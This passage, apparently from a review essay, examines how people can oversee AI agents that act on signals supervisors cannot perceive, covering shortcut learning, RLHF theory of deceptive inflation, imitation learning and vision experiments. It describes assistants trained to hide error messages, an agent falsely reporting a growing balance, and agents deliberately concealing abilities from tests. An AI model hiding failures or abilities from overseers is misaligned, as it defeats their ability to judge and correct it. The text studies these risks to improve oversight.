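# Overseeing agents that act on signals their human supervisors cannot perceive

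## When an agent senses what its supervisor cannot

People usually oversee a machine by watching what it does and judging whether it did well. This works less well when the machine acts on measurements they cannot perceive, such as the forces in a robot's joints, laser reflections from a road, or texture in an X-ray too faint for a doctor's eye. In *Universal Manipulation Exoskeleton*, for example, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to flip a box upright by pressing it against a fixed surface. Two moments in the task look identical on camera, with the gripper touching the box. In one, the gripper is pressing too weakly and the robot should press harder, while in the other there is enough friction and it should start the flip. Only the torque (twisting force) on the arm's joints distinguishes them, so a person who sees only those frames has no basis for choosing between the two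 actions.

The robot is an agent, a system that chooses actions or gives verdicts based on what it senses, as a self-driving car or a diagnostic model does. A supervisor is a person who trains, tests or monitors the agent, or who may overrule it. A channel is one stream of measurements, such as camera video or joint torque, and a cue is the pattern in a channel that a decision depends on. In the box example, the channel is joint torque and the cue is a reading high enough to mean that the box will not slip. The agent's policy is the rule, usually learned, that it uses to turn such readings into actions.

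An observation space is everything an agent or a person receives as input when making a decision. It depends on equipment as much as on biology. Someone watching the box on a screen feels no torque, while an operator wearing the exoskeleton that Liang and colleagues built feels the resistance the robot meets. So a cue that one person cannot perceive may still be perceptible to someone with different equipment.

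Observation mismatch occurs when an agent and its supervisor have different observation spaces, or tell different things apart in the same one. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) formalizes this by sorting all possible situations into groups, each made up of situations that a given observer cannot tell apart. Any conclusion the observer draws from what it perceives must apply to every situation in a group. The two moments with the box fall into one group for the person at the screen and into two for the robot. The person must therefore give "start the flip now" the same mark at both moments, and at one of them the mark is wrong.

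The human and the agent may each be able to distinguish some situations that the other cannot. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, a survey of how robots learn from demonstrations, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) point out that a human teacher often has much richer sensory information than the robot. If the teacher steers around an obstacle that the robot cannot detect, the robot learns to make the same detour when nothing is there. This is a nuisance for training, but the opposite mismatch is worse for oversight because the supervisor then has less information than the agent they are evaluating.

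### Three ways a cue escapes a person

Sometimes people cannot sense the signal at all. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar does the same with radio waves. A person can look at the data once it has been converted into an image, but whoever designed the conversion decided what to leave out.

A cue can also be too fine, faint or fast for people to notice, even when it reaches a sense they have. For example, image files carry traces of the camera and compression software in their pixel values, which a vision model can detect but a person looking at the photograph cannot. A robot may also record sensor data more accurately and at a higher rate than a person can, as Osa and colleagues note, so an event can begin and end before a person notices any change.

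Finally, people may be able to read every number that makes up a cue but miss the cue because there are too many numbers to combine. Brain tumours that look identical under the microscope can behave and respond to treatment very differently, as Al Sharie, Sawaftah and colleagues (2025) explain in *Methylation profiling in neuropathological tumors diagnosis*. The pattern of methyl groups, small chemical tags on the DNA, distinguishes these tumours, and the newest arrays read about 935,000 sites. A pathologist could look up the value at any one site without learning which kind of tumour it came from. Sill and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing CNS tumor diagnostics with expanded DNA methylation-based classification*, trained a classifier on 7,495 methylation profiles. It sorts tumours into 184 subclasses with 95% accuracy.

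People can consider only a few variables at once. In the experiment in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), people interpreted graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of each variable depends on the values of the others, so splitting the problem into parts helps little. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and people did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Doctors use scoring sheets and rules of thumb to avoid having to consider every variable at once, but no scoring sheet covers several hundred thousand variables.

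A cue that a person could have seen but missed is a different matter. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* recounts an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. Into the last scan the experimenters had faded a gorilla 48 times larger than the average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those twenty had looked directly at it. (How often this happens in ordinary practice is hard to say: the review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found just five papers that specifically tested for it in radiology.)

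People who oversee software agents can fail in a related way. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) checked the work by running tests and looking at the results, but their checks left out the one that could have revealed a hidden fault. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied substantially. More time or a better checklist might have helped them and the radiologists, but neither would let a person watching a screen see torque, which requires changing the observation space.

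### What the supervisor needs to see

Supervisors give feedback during training, test the agent before use, and monitor it in use. Only monitoring clearly requires them to perceive the cue itself.

Feedback is often given through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person compares two runs of behaviour and picks the better one. An algorithm estimates what the person values from many such choices, and the agent learns to behave in ways that score well on the estimate. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual mathematical model, in which the person tends to pick the run with the higher return, meaning its total value by the person's real preferences, and does so more reliably when the gap is wider. Earlier theory assumed that the person sees everything that happened. Lang and colleagues drop that assumption, and give the example of an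 assistant that installs software and can send error messages to a place where the user never sees them. A user who assumes that no error message means success will prefer the run with the hidden error, and training then reinforces hiding errors.

So the person giving feedback needs to see the consequences of the robot's actions. They don't need torque readings if they can see whether the box ended up standing, but they do when the outcome is hidden, as when the same robot has to push a large box backwards until no gap remains among the objects behind it.

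A tester needs correct answers that do not come from the agent, and conditions that differ from those of training. Models that give verdicts are often scored by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case, such as a scan with a tumour, above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Testers can also use AUC to measure how much information a model's internal features carry about a suspected cue. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang, who filtered the internal features of a model that reads pathology slides. The AUC for identifying a slide's hospital from those features fell from 0.948 to 0.579, not far above guessing. The AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so diagnosis evidently needed little of the hospital information.

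Zhang knew which cue to look for. When nobody knows, the usual precaution is external validation, which means testing on data from places or equipment absent from the training set. This varies many things at once, including some that no one suspects, but only those that happen to differ between the sites. Agents that act over many steps also face too many conditions to test them all. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list all the possible action sequences and failures beforehand, and that reviewing outputs does not reliably catch the errors, so people have to judge the agent's operations while it runs.

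Monitoring of that kind is the supervisor's most demanding job, because they have to judge the run before they see its outcome. Someone watching the robot hold still against the box might think it has stalled and stop it, when it is correctly building up pressure. A supervisor doing this job needs the cue, or a display that tracks it closely, in time to act. Researchers can measure how well people judge success and failure using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes judged correctly and the share of failures judged correctly. If an agent succeeds in 90 runs out of 100, an observer who calls every run a success is right 90% of the time but catches none of the failures, so their balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as guessing.

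### Invisible does not mean wrong

A cue that people cannot perceive is not necessarily unreliable, but research on unreliable cues is part of the reason such cues seem suspect. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped many separate failures of neural networks under the name shortcut learning. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not when conditions change. For example, a network that seems to recognise cows may fail on a cow at the beach because it relied on the grass in most of its training pictures of cows.

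Their toy experiment shows why ordinary testing misses this. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with every star in the top right or bottom left of the picture and every moon in one of the other two corners. At least three rules fit such pictures: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by location. These rules all give the right answer on new pictures made the same way, so testing on such pictures can't show which one the network learned. When the shapes appeared in new positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned location.

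Animals take shortcuts as well. Geirhos and colleagues relay a story, based on one researcher's recollection, about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by seeing subtle differences in colour. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour. The experimenters had assumed that the rats relied on sight, as they themselves would have.

Research on shortcut learning came late to robotics, as *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) observes. One recent study, *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), examines robot policies that follow an irrelevant visual cue instead of their instructions. Its test swaps the training pairs, so that the robot receives instruction A with the cue that used to accompany instruction B, and vice versa. A robust policy will carry out the instruction rather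 than follow the cue as a shortcut policy does.

Crossing also works on cues that nobody can see, provided that the experimenter can manipulate them. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) used JPEG compression, whose settings leave faint traces in a picture's pixels. They defined 22 settings and randomly assigned one to each class of object in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They then trained networks on versions of ImageNet that differed in how often pictures carried their class's setting. A weak link did no noticeable harm. As the link grew stronger, the networks got worse at recognising objects in ordinary test pictures and better on test pictures that carried the same artificial link. Such links also arise naturally. In a large collection of captioned web images, for instance, football pictures tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures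 of plots of land. Natural links can be weak, though. In the original ImageNet, the association between JPEG settings and content is 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, far below the strongest versions in the experiment.

In the same work, sensitivity to faint pixel traces partly explains why some vision models are good at telling generated images from real photographs. A trace that misleads a model about what a picture shows can be sound evidence of where the picture came from. A cue's validity depends on the task and its visibility depends on the observer, so both valid and invalid cues can be visible or invisible to a supervisor.

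| | Valid cue | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| People can see it | Shape, for telling stars from moons in the toy task of Geirhos and colleagues | Grass, for recognising cows, also from Geirhos and colleagues |
| People cannot see it | DNA methylation pattern, for naming a brain tumour, as Al Sharie and colleagues describe | JPEG traces, for recognising objects, in the experiments of Stojnić and colleagues |

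Rejecting every verdict that lacks a visible reason would discard the methylation diagnosis along with the JPEG artefact, while accepting them all would let the artefact through. Copying the human rule doesn't solve this either, because the aim in medicine or safety-critical work may be to improve on human performance, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge.

An invisible pattern may be recoverable from a model's internal features even if the model does not rely on it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* makes this distinction for information about a scanner or hospital. Similarly, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) mention in *ShortKit-ML* that researchers have recovered patients' race from the features of X-ray models. That alone does not show that any diagnosis depends on race. Showing dependence requires changing the cue and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

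An agent can also make mistakes when it relies on a valid signal. *Enhancing the accuracy of molecular classification of pediatric CNS tumors* (2026) tested methylation classifiers on samples from 96 children. Classification agreed with the full pathological diagnosis in 66 of 75 brain tumours and refined the diagnosis in 41, but the classifiers occasionally gave high-confidence labels to tissue that was not tumour. Pathologists can catch such errors because they can also examine the tissue under a microscope and interpret what they see themselves.

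## What proofs say about judging with less information than the agent

A supervisor with no instrument for checking what happened must guess, and the agent is then trained on that guess. Lang and colleagues worked out mathematically what an agent learns when such guesses are wrong. A made-up example illustrates their model.

A robot has to plug in a connector that should latch. It can detect from its joint torque whether the latch has caught, but its supervisor watches on video, where latched and unlatched connectors look the same. A latched connector is worth 10 and an unlatched one −10. Pushing slowly and carefully always works but carries a time penalty of 3, leaving a value of 7. Pushing quickly carries no penalty but latches the connector only 40% of the time, so its average value is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2. The robot should therefore push carefully.

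The supervisor knows that careful pushes always latch, but believes that quick ones latch 90% of the time. (That figure is invented too, though robot experiments described later measure how optimistic judgements from video are.)

### How a guess becomes a reward

Call everything that happened in a run s, and what the supervisor saw of it o. In the model of Lang and colleagues, the supervisor sees only o and holds a belief B, which gives a probability to each run that could lie behind it. They value a clip at its expected return, which is the average of the true returns of those runs, weighted by B. When they compare two clips, they prefer the first with probability

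1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

where d is the expected return of the first clip minus that of the second, and β measures how consistently the supervisor picks the better one. To this supervisor, a quick push looks worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8 and a careful one 7, so d is 1. With β set to 1, they prefer the quick push in about 73% of comparisons.

The learning algorithm inverts the formula, so from a preference of 73% it infers that the quick push is better by 1. This would be correct if the supervisor had seen everything, as ordinary RLHF assumes. Here the algorithm recovers only how good a run looks to someone who saw the video, and the agent learns to maximize that. Training therefore picks the quick push, which looks worth 8 but is worth −2, over the careful push, which is worth 7.

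If the supervisor believes that a share b of quick pushes latch, they value a quick push at 20b − 10, which exceeds 7 whenever b is above 85%. This condition does not depend on the true rate. The supervisor would value a quick push just as highly if it never latched, provided that it looked the same on video and their belief did not change.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure the supervisor's mistakes with two quantities. The overestimation error of a run is how much better it looks than it is, or zero if it doesn't look better. The underestimation error is how much worse it looks than it is, or zero if it doesn't look worse. Every quick push looks worth 8 to the supervisor, who overestimates it by 18 if the connector has not latched and underestimates it by 2 if it has. Averaged over all quick pushes, the overestimation error is 0.6 × 18 = 10.8 and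 the underestimation error is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Both errors are zero for careful pushes.

These averages define two ways for a policy to go wrong compared with a reference policy, usually the truly best one:

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error is higher than the reference policy's and it also looks better than the reference policy.
- A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error is lower than the reference policy's and it is also truly worse than the reference policy.

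The quick push is a case of deceptive inflation. The definition doesn't require the robot to intend anything, since it refers only to false beliefs that arise systematically and are rewarded in training.

Overjustification appears when the supervisor is too pessimistic. Suppose quick pushes latch 95% of the time, which makes them worth 9, but the supervisor believes the rate is 80% and values them at 6. Careful pushes are still worth 7, and the supervisor values them correctly. Training now selects the careful push because the supervisor underrates the quick one, and 2 points are lost per connector. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting detailing last week's work, which leaves the advisor better informed but no time to discuss what to do next.

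The main theorem (Theorem 4.5) shows that deceptive inflation and overjustification are the only ways to fail. If the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the learned policy must show one or both of these failures relative to the truly best one. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same view for the supervisor, that the supervisor chooses by the formula above, and that the algorithm has unlimited comparisons and wrongly assumes the supervisor sees everything.

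The proof starts from the fact that, for any run, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals how good the run looks minus how good it is. Averaging over runs gives the same equation for a policy. The learned policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so this gap must be larger for the learned policy. With the optimistic supervisor, the quick push looks worth 8 but is worth −2, a gap of 10, while the careful push has a gap of zero. A larger gap requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation makes the learned policy a case of deceptive inflation, because it also looks better, and less underestimation makes it a case of overjustification, because it is also worse.

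Under the theorem, a wrong belief can still be harmless. A supervisor who thinks that quick pushes latch 60% of the time is off by 20 percentage points, but the quick push then looks worth only 2, so the robot still learns the careful one. The theorem also sets no limit on how large the loss can be. Lang and colleagues construct small cases in which the learned behaviour is better than it looks but still far from the best, and others in which it looks better than it is but is still the best available. So finding that people overrate an agent does not show that training chose the wrong policy.

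### Suspicion and accurate beliefs

A supervisor's suspicion may have to be strong to deter an agent from hiding failures. In an example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installing software can hide the error message when an installation fails. A visible failure scores −5 and a hidden one scores −(5 + r), where r is how much the user minds the hiding. Training favours hiding whenever the user believes the probability that a silent log conceals a failure is below 5/(5 + r). If r is 1, the user has to think this is more than 83% likely before training stops favouring hiding.

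Such strong suspicion creates another problem when the installation is unlikely to succeed. The assistant should not attempt it, but not attempting it also produces a silent log. A very suspicious user gives that log a low rating, so the assistant learns to attempt the installation and let the failure show. With a less suspicious user, it learns to attempt the installation and hide the failure. No level of suspicion teaches it not to attempt the installation in this case.

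Sufficiently accurate beliefs would solve the problem. Lang and colleagues prove that a supervisor who knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly about its environment gives every policy its correct average value, even if the supervisor sees nothing. They call this unrealistic, and the connector example shows why. Suppose the robot can also push quickly, feel for the latch, and add a careful push only if the latch has not caught. This policy is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 7 = 8.2, more than either simple push. Suppose also that the supervisor has correctly learned that quick pushes latch 40% of the time. When the new policy stops after a quick push, the connector has always latched, but the supervisor still applies the 40% rate and scores the clip at −2. The policy then looks worth 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 7 = 3.4, so training settles on the careful push, which is worth 7. The 40% rate, which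 was right for the old policy, is wrong here because the new policy uses torque to decide when to stop.

In some cases no way of choosing between clips would work. Lang and colleagues give an abstract example, adapted here to a robot plugging in a connector. One kind of push always leaves the connector looking seated, but only loosely latched. Another latches it firmly but occasionally lets it slip out in full view. The robot can also leave the connector out altogether. Loose and firm connections look the same, so they must get the same mark. If that mark is higher than the mark for a connector that is out, training favours the loose push, because it never slips; if it is lower, training favours leaving the connector out. Neither leads the robot to the firm push, which is the best of the three options.

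### What the feedback leaves open

Part of the problem is that the algorithm is designed as if the supervisor saw everything. Lang and colleagues show that giving it an exact description of the supervisor's beliefs helps but may not be enough.

Let L be the value of a latched connector and U that of an unlatched one, with the value of leaving the connector untouched set to zero, since comparisons reveal only differences. The algorithm now treats the supervisor's value of 8 for a quick push as a weighted average, so 0.9L + 0.1U = 8. The true values, L = 10 and U = −10, fit this equation. So do 8 and 8, which would mean that latching makes no difference, and 7 and 17, which would mean that an unlatched connector is better. More comparisons of the same kind give the same equation. Clips of careful pushes reveal only L minus the penalty for going slowly, which is also unknown.

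Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the ambiguity (Theorem 5.2). It consists of every change to the return function that meets two conditions. First, the change must average to zero under the supervisor's belief for every possible clip, so that it never affects their choices. Second, changing the values of individual states, such as "latched" or "unlatched", must be able to produce it, because a run's return in the model is the sum of its states' values. In their notation the ambiguity is ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**, where **B** turns true returns into the expected returns of clips and **Γ** turns the values of states into returns. If only the zero change meets both conditions, the feedback determines the return function up to a constant, which does not affect the best policy. Otherwise no amount of this kind of feedback can determine it even up to a constant.

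A few clips of a different kind can remove the ambiguity. Suppose that in some runs the robot tugs on the connector after pushing, with no penalty, and the supervisor can see whether it holds. Comparing a connector that held with one that came loose shows that L − U = 20. Substituting U = L − 20 into 0.9L + 0.1U = 8 gives L − 2 = 8, so L is 10 and U is −10. The careful clips then reveal the penalty of 3. The robot knows from its own torque readings how often quick pushes latch, so it can work out that they are worth −2 and choose the careful push. The supervisor doesn't need to see a tug in ordinary runs, as long as a latched connector is worth the same with or without one.

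Nobody knows a real supervisor's belief exactly, but the resulting error can be small. If the engineers assume 80% instead of 90%, the same calculation gives L = 12 and U = −8. A quick push then seems worth 0 instead of −2, and the robot still chooses the careful one. Lang and colleagues prove more generally (Theorem 5.4) that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed belief causes an at most proportional error in the inferred returns. The constant of proportionality can be large when the clips barely determine some value.

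They also tried the correction on their two software tasks, with a simulated user whose beliefs they set. In one task the assistant installs drivers and can then try to install CUDA, software for running programs on a graphics card. In the other it installs Python and can then add NumPy, a library for numerical work.

| Task and chance of success | How the user reads a silent log | Ordinary RLHF learns to | RLHF that models the belief learns to | Best policy |
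|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% likely a hidden failure | Install and hide errors | Install and hide errors | Install with normal logs |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% likely a hidden failure | Install with normal logs | Stop after the drivers | Stop after the drivers |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% likely a success | Skip NumPy | Install with normal logs | Install with normal logs |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% likely a success | Install with long logs the user dislikes | Install with normal logs | Install with normal logs |

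Modelling the human's belief repaired three of the four cases, but only the two NumPy repairs count as support for the theory, because the feedback in those cases leaves no ambiguity. Some ambiguity remains in both CUDA cases because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The algorithm got one of these right, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck. Modelling the belief can also do harm when ambiguity remains. Lang and colleagues construct an example in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF would.

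### Beliefs about features

A person watching a robot thinks something like "it has hold of the ball" rather than assigning probabilities to every possible history of the scene. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes a belief as a list of features, with a number for how strongly the person thinks each is present. The paper cites an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched on video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the algorithm had the information that they believed the ball was in the hand, it could credit their approval to grasping instead of hovering.

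In this version, the return of a run is calculated by multiplying each feature's strength in the run by how much the person values that feature, then adding the results. The person's feedback is the same sum, but uses the strengths they believe the features have. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the feedback leaves no ambiguity about the return. A sufficient condition is that the true feature strengths of every possible run can be written as a weighted sum of the strengths that the person perceives in the clips (Theorem 2.11). This condition requires the clips, as the person perceives them, to vary enough to reveal how much the person values each relevant feature.

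In one example, a person rates four pieces of computer code based on security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Only one piece contains a vulnerability, and the person misses it. Their ratings therefore determine how much they value the other three features but carry no information about vulnerabilities, so a return function that rewards vulnerabilities fits the ratings as well as the true one does. If a fifth piece is added with a vulnerability that the person notices, the ratings determine how much the person values all four features. This holds even though the person still misses the first vulnerability, provided that the algorithm takes that mistake into account.

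The fifth piece of code does the same job as the tug test. Training requires only some examples in which the supervisor can recognise a hidden failure, but the algorithm must have a way to detect it in the rest. The robot's torque readings help only if somebody has established which readings mean "unlatched".

Engineers rarely know which features a supervisor has in mind. Lang and Forré prove that engineers can use a broader model instead, as long as it can represent every combination of true returns and feedback that the supervisor's own model could produce (Theorem 3.2). If the broader model leaves no ambiguity, any set of values in it that fits the feedback gives the right returns. However, a broader model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the supervisor's own, so it may need more varied clips. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of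 large AI models, from which researchers can extract many features that people understand. Their results are theoretical.

### When a second observer helps

A simpler idea is to show the clips to more people. Mahran gives an exact condition for when this adds information, based only on which situations each observer can tell apart. The condition relies on the lemma that an observer must judge two situations the same way if they look the same to that observer, which is why the person watching the box had to give both moments the same mark. The lemma also applies to an automatic monitor's alarm and to an observer's report about its own abilities.

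Observers therefore cannot discover their own blind spots by looking at one situation at a time. The supervisor watching the video has no sign that it omits anything, and a pass on a test that is too coarse for the task looks the same as a pass on an adequate one. (Showing two situations side by side counts as a new situation, so people may then notice a difference they would otherwise miss.) The same reasoning limits what tests can establish about an agent that deliberately hides an ability, which is Mahran's main concern.

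Adding an observer lets a group tell more situations apart only if the new observer can distinguish at least one pair that nobody else in the group can. Mahran illustrates this with solutions to a maths problem, each with a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed, which makes twenty kinds of solution. A judge who reads only the answer can sort them into ten groups, and a second judge who reads only the reasoning can sort them into two. Together they can tell all twenty kinds apart, so the second judge helps a great deal despite making far fewer distinctions alone.

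By this criterion, ten more people watching the same video of the connector add nothing, while a cheap microphone that picks up the click of the latch solves the problem. But the criterion counts any new distinction, even if it doesn't help anyone judge whether a connector has latched. A thermal camera would meet it just by showing which connectors are warm.

Mahran's theory also treats perception as exact and constant, though Mahran acknowledges that real discrimination is noisy. The noise matters when deciding whether to add supervisors with the same perceptual abilities. Four of the 24 radiologists in the gorilla experiment reported the gorilla, so a second reader of the same scans can help when the first one's attention lapses.

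### Copying a demonstrator who senses something else

Missing information can also be a problem in imitation learning, where the agent copies what a person does and nobody has to judge the results. The demonstrator may have chosen each action using information that the learner lacks.

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) considers drones that film traffic from above to teach a car when to accelerate. The drones record the cars' positions and speeds but cannot see the tail lights of the car in front, which the human drivers also watch. In a simplified version, position and tail light each take the value 0 or 1, and the right action is to accelerate exactly when the two values match. The drivers always get this right and score 1. The tail light is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the position, so in the drone footage the drivers seem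 to accelerate at random, half the time for each position value. A learner that reproduces this pattern perfectly is right half the time and scores 0.5 on average. Better statistics would not help, because the learner already matches the drivers' recorded behaviour exactly.

Zhang and colleagues prove when a learner can safely copy a demonstrator, given only a diagram of what influences what. Some set of the learner's inputs must account for every link between the demonstrator's action and the outcome, other than the action's own effect. The tail light breaks this condition because it affects both what the driver does and whether that turns out well. If it affected only the driver's action, the learner could copy safely without seeing it. The condition is necessary and sufficient for a guarantee that covers every environment consistent with the diagram. When it fails, the learner can sometimes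 still find a policy that works by using the numbers in the data.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) shows that a learner imitating a better-informed teacher learns the average of what the teacher does across all the situations that look the same to the learner. In one example, they choose between doors. The first door needs a long code and gives a reward of 1. The others open without a code, but one gives 2 and the rest give −2, and only the teacher knows which one is good. The teacher always opens the good door, but because that door changes from one occasion to the next, the learner learns to pick one of the doors without a code at random. With four doors in total, this earns an average of (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.67, although the learner could have earned 1 by learning the code.

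A similar averaging happens in RLHF when the supervisor sees too little. The imitation learner averages the teacher's actions over situations that look alike to it, weighted by how often each occurs in training. The RLHF supervisor averages the values of situations that look alike to them, weighted by how likely they believe each one is. Either average can lead to an action that is wrong in every one of those situations.

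Weihs and colleagues reduce the damage by having the learner copy the teacher only where it can predict the teacher's action from its own observations, and learn from rewards everywhere else. Across thirteen simulated tasks, this did better than copying alone, rewards alone or simple combinations of the two. But the simulators supplied correct rewards, and a supervisor who cannot tell whether a connector has latched cannot supply them, so the method does not carry over directly to that case.

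A learner can sometimes work out the missing information for itself. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied a game with five levers, one of which is correct for the whole round. The expert knows which lever is correct, while the learner gets only a noisy signal after each pull of whether it was right. Learners that practised the game themselves during training came to match the expert whenever the signal carried any information. Learners that only studied recordings of the expert often failed, depending on how noisy the signal and the expert were. When they failed, they chose a lever at random and kept pulling it, and after 2,000 pulls they were still right only one time in five.

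A recording of an expert makes past actions look like good evidence, because the expert's last pull was almost certainly correct and repeating it is sensible. A learner that repeats its own first guess for the same reason is treating that guess as expert advice. Swamy and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated control tasks, where a record of past events helped the learners that practised and made the others worse.

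The positive result applies only when the hidden fact stays the same long enough to leave traces and early mistakes can be reversed. That rules out a tail light that changes from moment to moment, but the result might apply to a robot learning from an operator who can feel when a connector latches, if the robot can push again and watch how the connector responds without breaking anything.

A human demonstrator who senses less than the robot causes less trouble. Zhang and colleagues show that a robot can match the demonstrator's performance by copying if it has every input the demonstrator used and nothing hidden affects the demonstrator's choices. But copying also limits the robot to that performance. A person who cannot feel the latch is sensible to push carefully every time, and a robot that copies them earns 7 per connector when it could earn 8.2 by using its sense of torque.

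### Assumptions that real supervisors break

The formula for choosing between clips assumes that people work out average returns and choose accordingly, apart from some randomness. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that this is false. They consider the assumption optimistic and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad, but they have not proved this. Some departures from the assumption would help. For example, a supervisor who marks down every quick push on principle, whatever they think the odds are, would teach the robot the right thing. But there is evidence that inflation also occurs with real people. Lang and Forré cite work by Wen and colleagues in which language models trained with RLHF led people with limited time or competence to overrate the models' answers and programs.

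The model also has a single supervisor with fixed beliefs, but companies usually combine ratings from many people. Suppose half the raters believe quick pushes latch 90% of the time and half believe 70%. With β at 1, the optimistic half prefers the quick push in 73% of comparisons and the other half in 5%, or 39% overall, so the robot learns the careful push. If three quarters of the raters were optimists, the overall figure would be 56% and the robot would learn the quick push. What the agent learns can therefore depend on who does the rating, and an algorithm that corrects for one belief would be wrong for most raters.

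Perhaps the most serious gap concerns failures the supervisor has never thought of. Modelling a belief helps because the belief gives the hidden event some probability, such as a 10% chance that the connector is loose. A supervisor who has never heard of a connector failing to latch puts that chance at zero. Their mark for a quick push then equals L, with no contribution from U, and they will not think to ask for a tug test.

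Finally, the model assumes that what the supervisor sees depends only on the state of the world, and not on what the agent chooses to tell them. Many agents now report on their own work. Lang and colleagues give the example of a system that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the balance is growing. They also suggest that supervisors could question the agent about what it has sensed, but that works only if its answers reflect what it has detected. Later experiments on translation tested whether they do.

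## Laboratory comparisons of human and machine vision

In the connector example, the robot's extra information comes from torque readings, while its supervisor has only video. A diagnostic model and a radiologist, however, can receive exactly the same picture. To find out whether people and machines still rely on different cues, researchers alter pictures in controlled ways and compare how the answers change. Most of this work uses image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of categories such as cat, ship or truck. Most of the classifiers described below are designs from the 2010s, so the results show what a network can learn from pictures but are weak evidence of how the best models of 2026 behave.

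### Coarse shapes and fine detail

Many of the experiments depend on spatial frequency, the rate at which brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. In a photograph of a woollen jumper on a white chair, the large light and dark areas have a low frequency and the individual stitches have a high one. A low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies, which blurs the picture so that the stitches vanish but the jumper is still recognisable. A high-pass filter keeps the high frequencies, leaving stitches and thin outlines on an even grey background. Both filters treat the picture as a sum of broad and fine wave patterns, weaken or remove some of them, and recombine what remains.

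In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, into low-frequency and high-frequency parts. They gave both parts to a network trained on ordinary pictures. They present eight pictures for which the network classified the high-frequency part correctly and the low-frequency part wrongly. People would do the reverse, because the low-frequency part looks almost the same as the original and the high-frequency part is barely visible. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the effect, so the examples don't show how common it is.

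A second experiment suggests that fine detail is usually the lesser influence. Wang and colleagues trained new networks on only one part of each picture and tested them on ordinary pictures. Networks trained on the low-frequency parts were right 62% to 77% of the time, depending on where the cut-off lay. Those trained on the high-frequency parts were right only 9% to 20% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. (The comparison is a little unfair to fine detail, since an ordinary picture looks much more like its blurred version than like its high-frequency part.)

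Networks also tend to learn coarse patterns before fine ones, which *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) describes as a general principle. This could make the mismatch hard for a supervisor to notice, because a network that relies mainly on coarse shapes will agree with people about most pictures and differ only where the fine detail indicates a different answer.

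### Training on labels that look wrong

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a network give a wrong answer. In the best-known case, researchers added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. People could not see any change, but the network classified the new picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that such alterations work because they change patterns that help to classify ordinary pictures. Many researchers had instead attributed the errors to a quirk of the networks or of the training sample.

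Their definitions make this precise. A feature f is any rule that turns a picture x into a number, such as how furry the picture looks, scaled so that it averages zero. Suppose there are two categories, with the label y equal to +1 for one and −1 for the other. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, so that

average of y · f(x) > 0.

It is robust if this remains true when an adversary makes the most damaging change δ to each picture, within a set limit on size:

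average of the lowest possible y · f(x + δ) > 0.

A useful feature is non-robust if an adversary can reverse its correlation with the label. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, even one that is non-robust or that people cannot see.

To test whether non-robust features are useful on their own, Ilyas and colleagues altered a picture of, for example, a dog very slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". A whole training set made this way looks mislabelled to a person, who still sees the original objects. They trained a new network on this set and tested the network on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.

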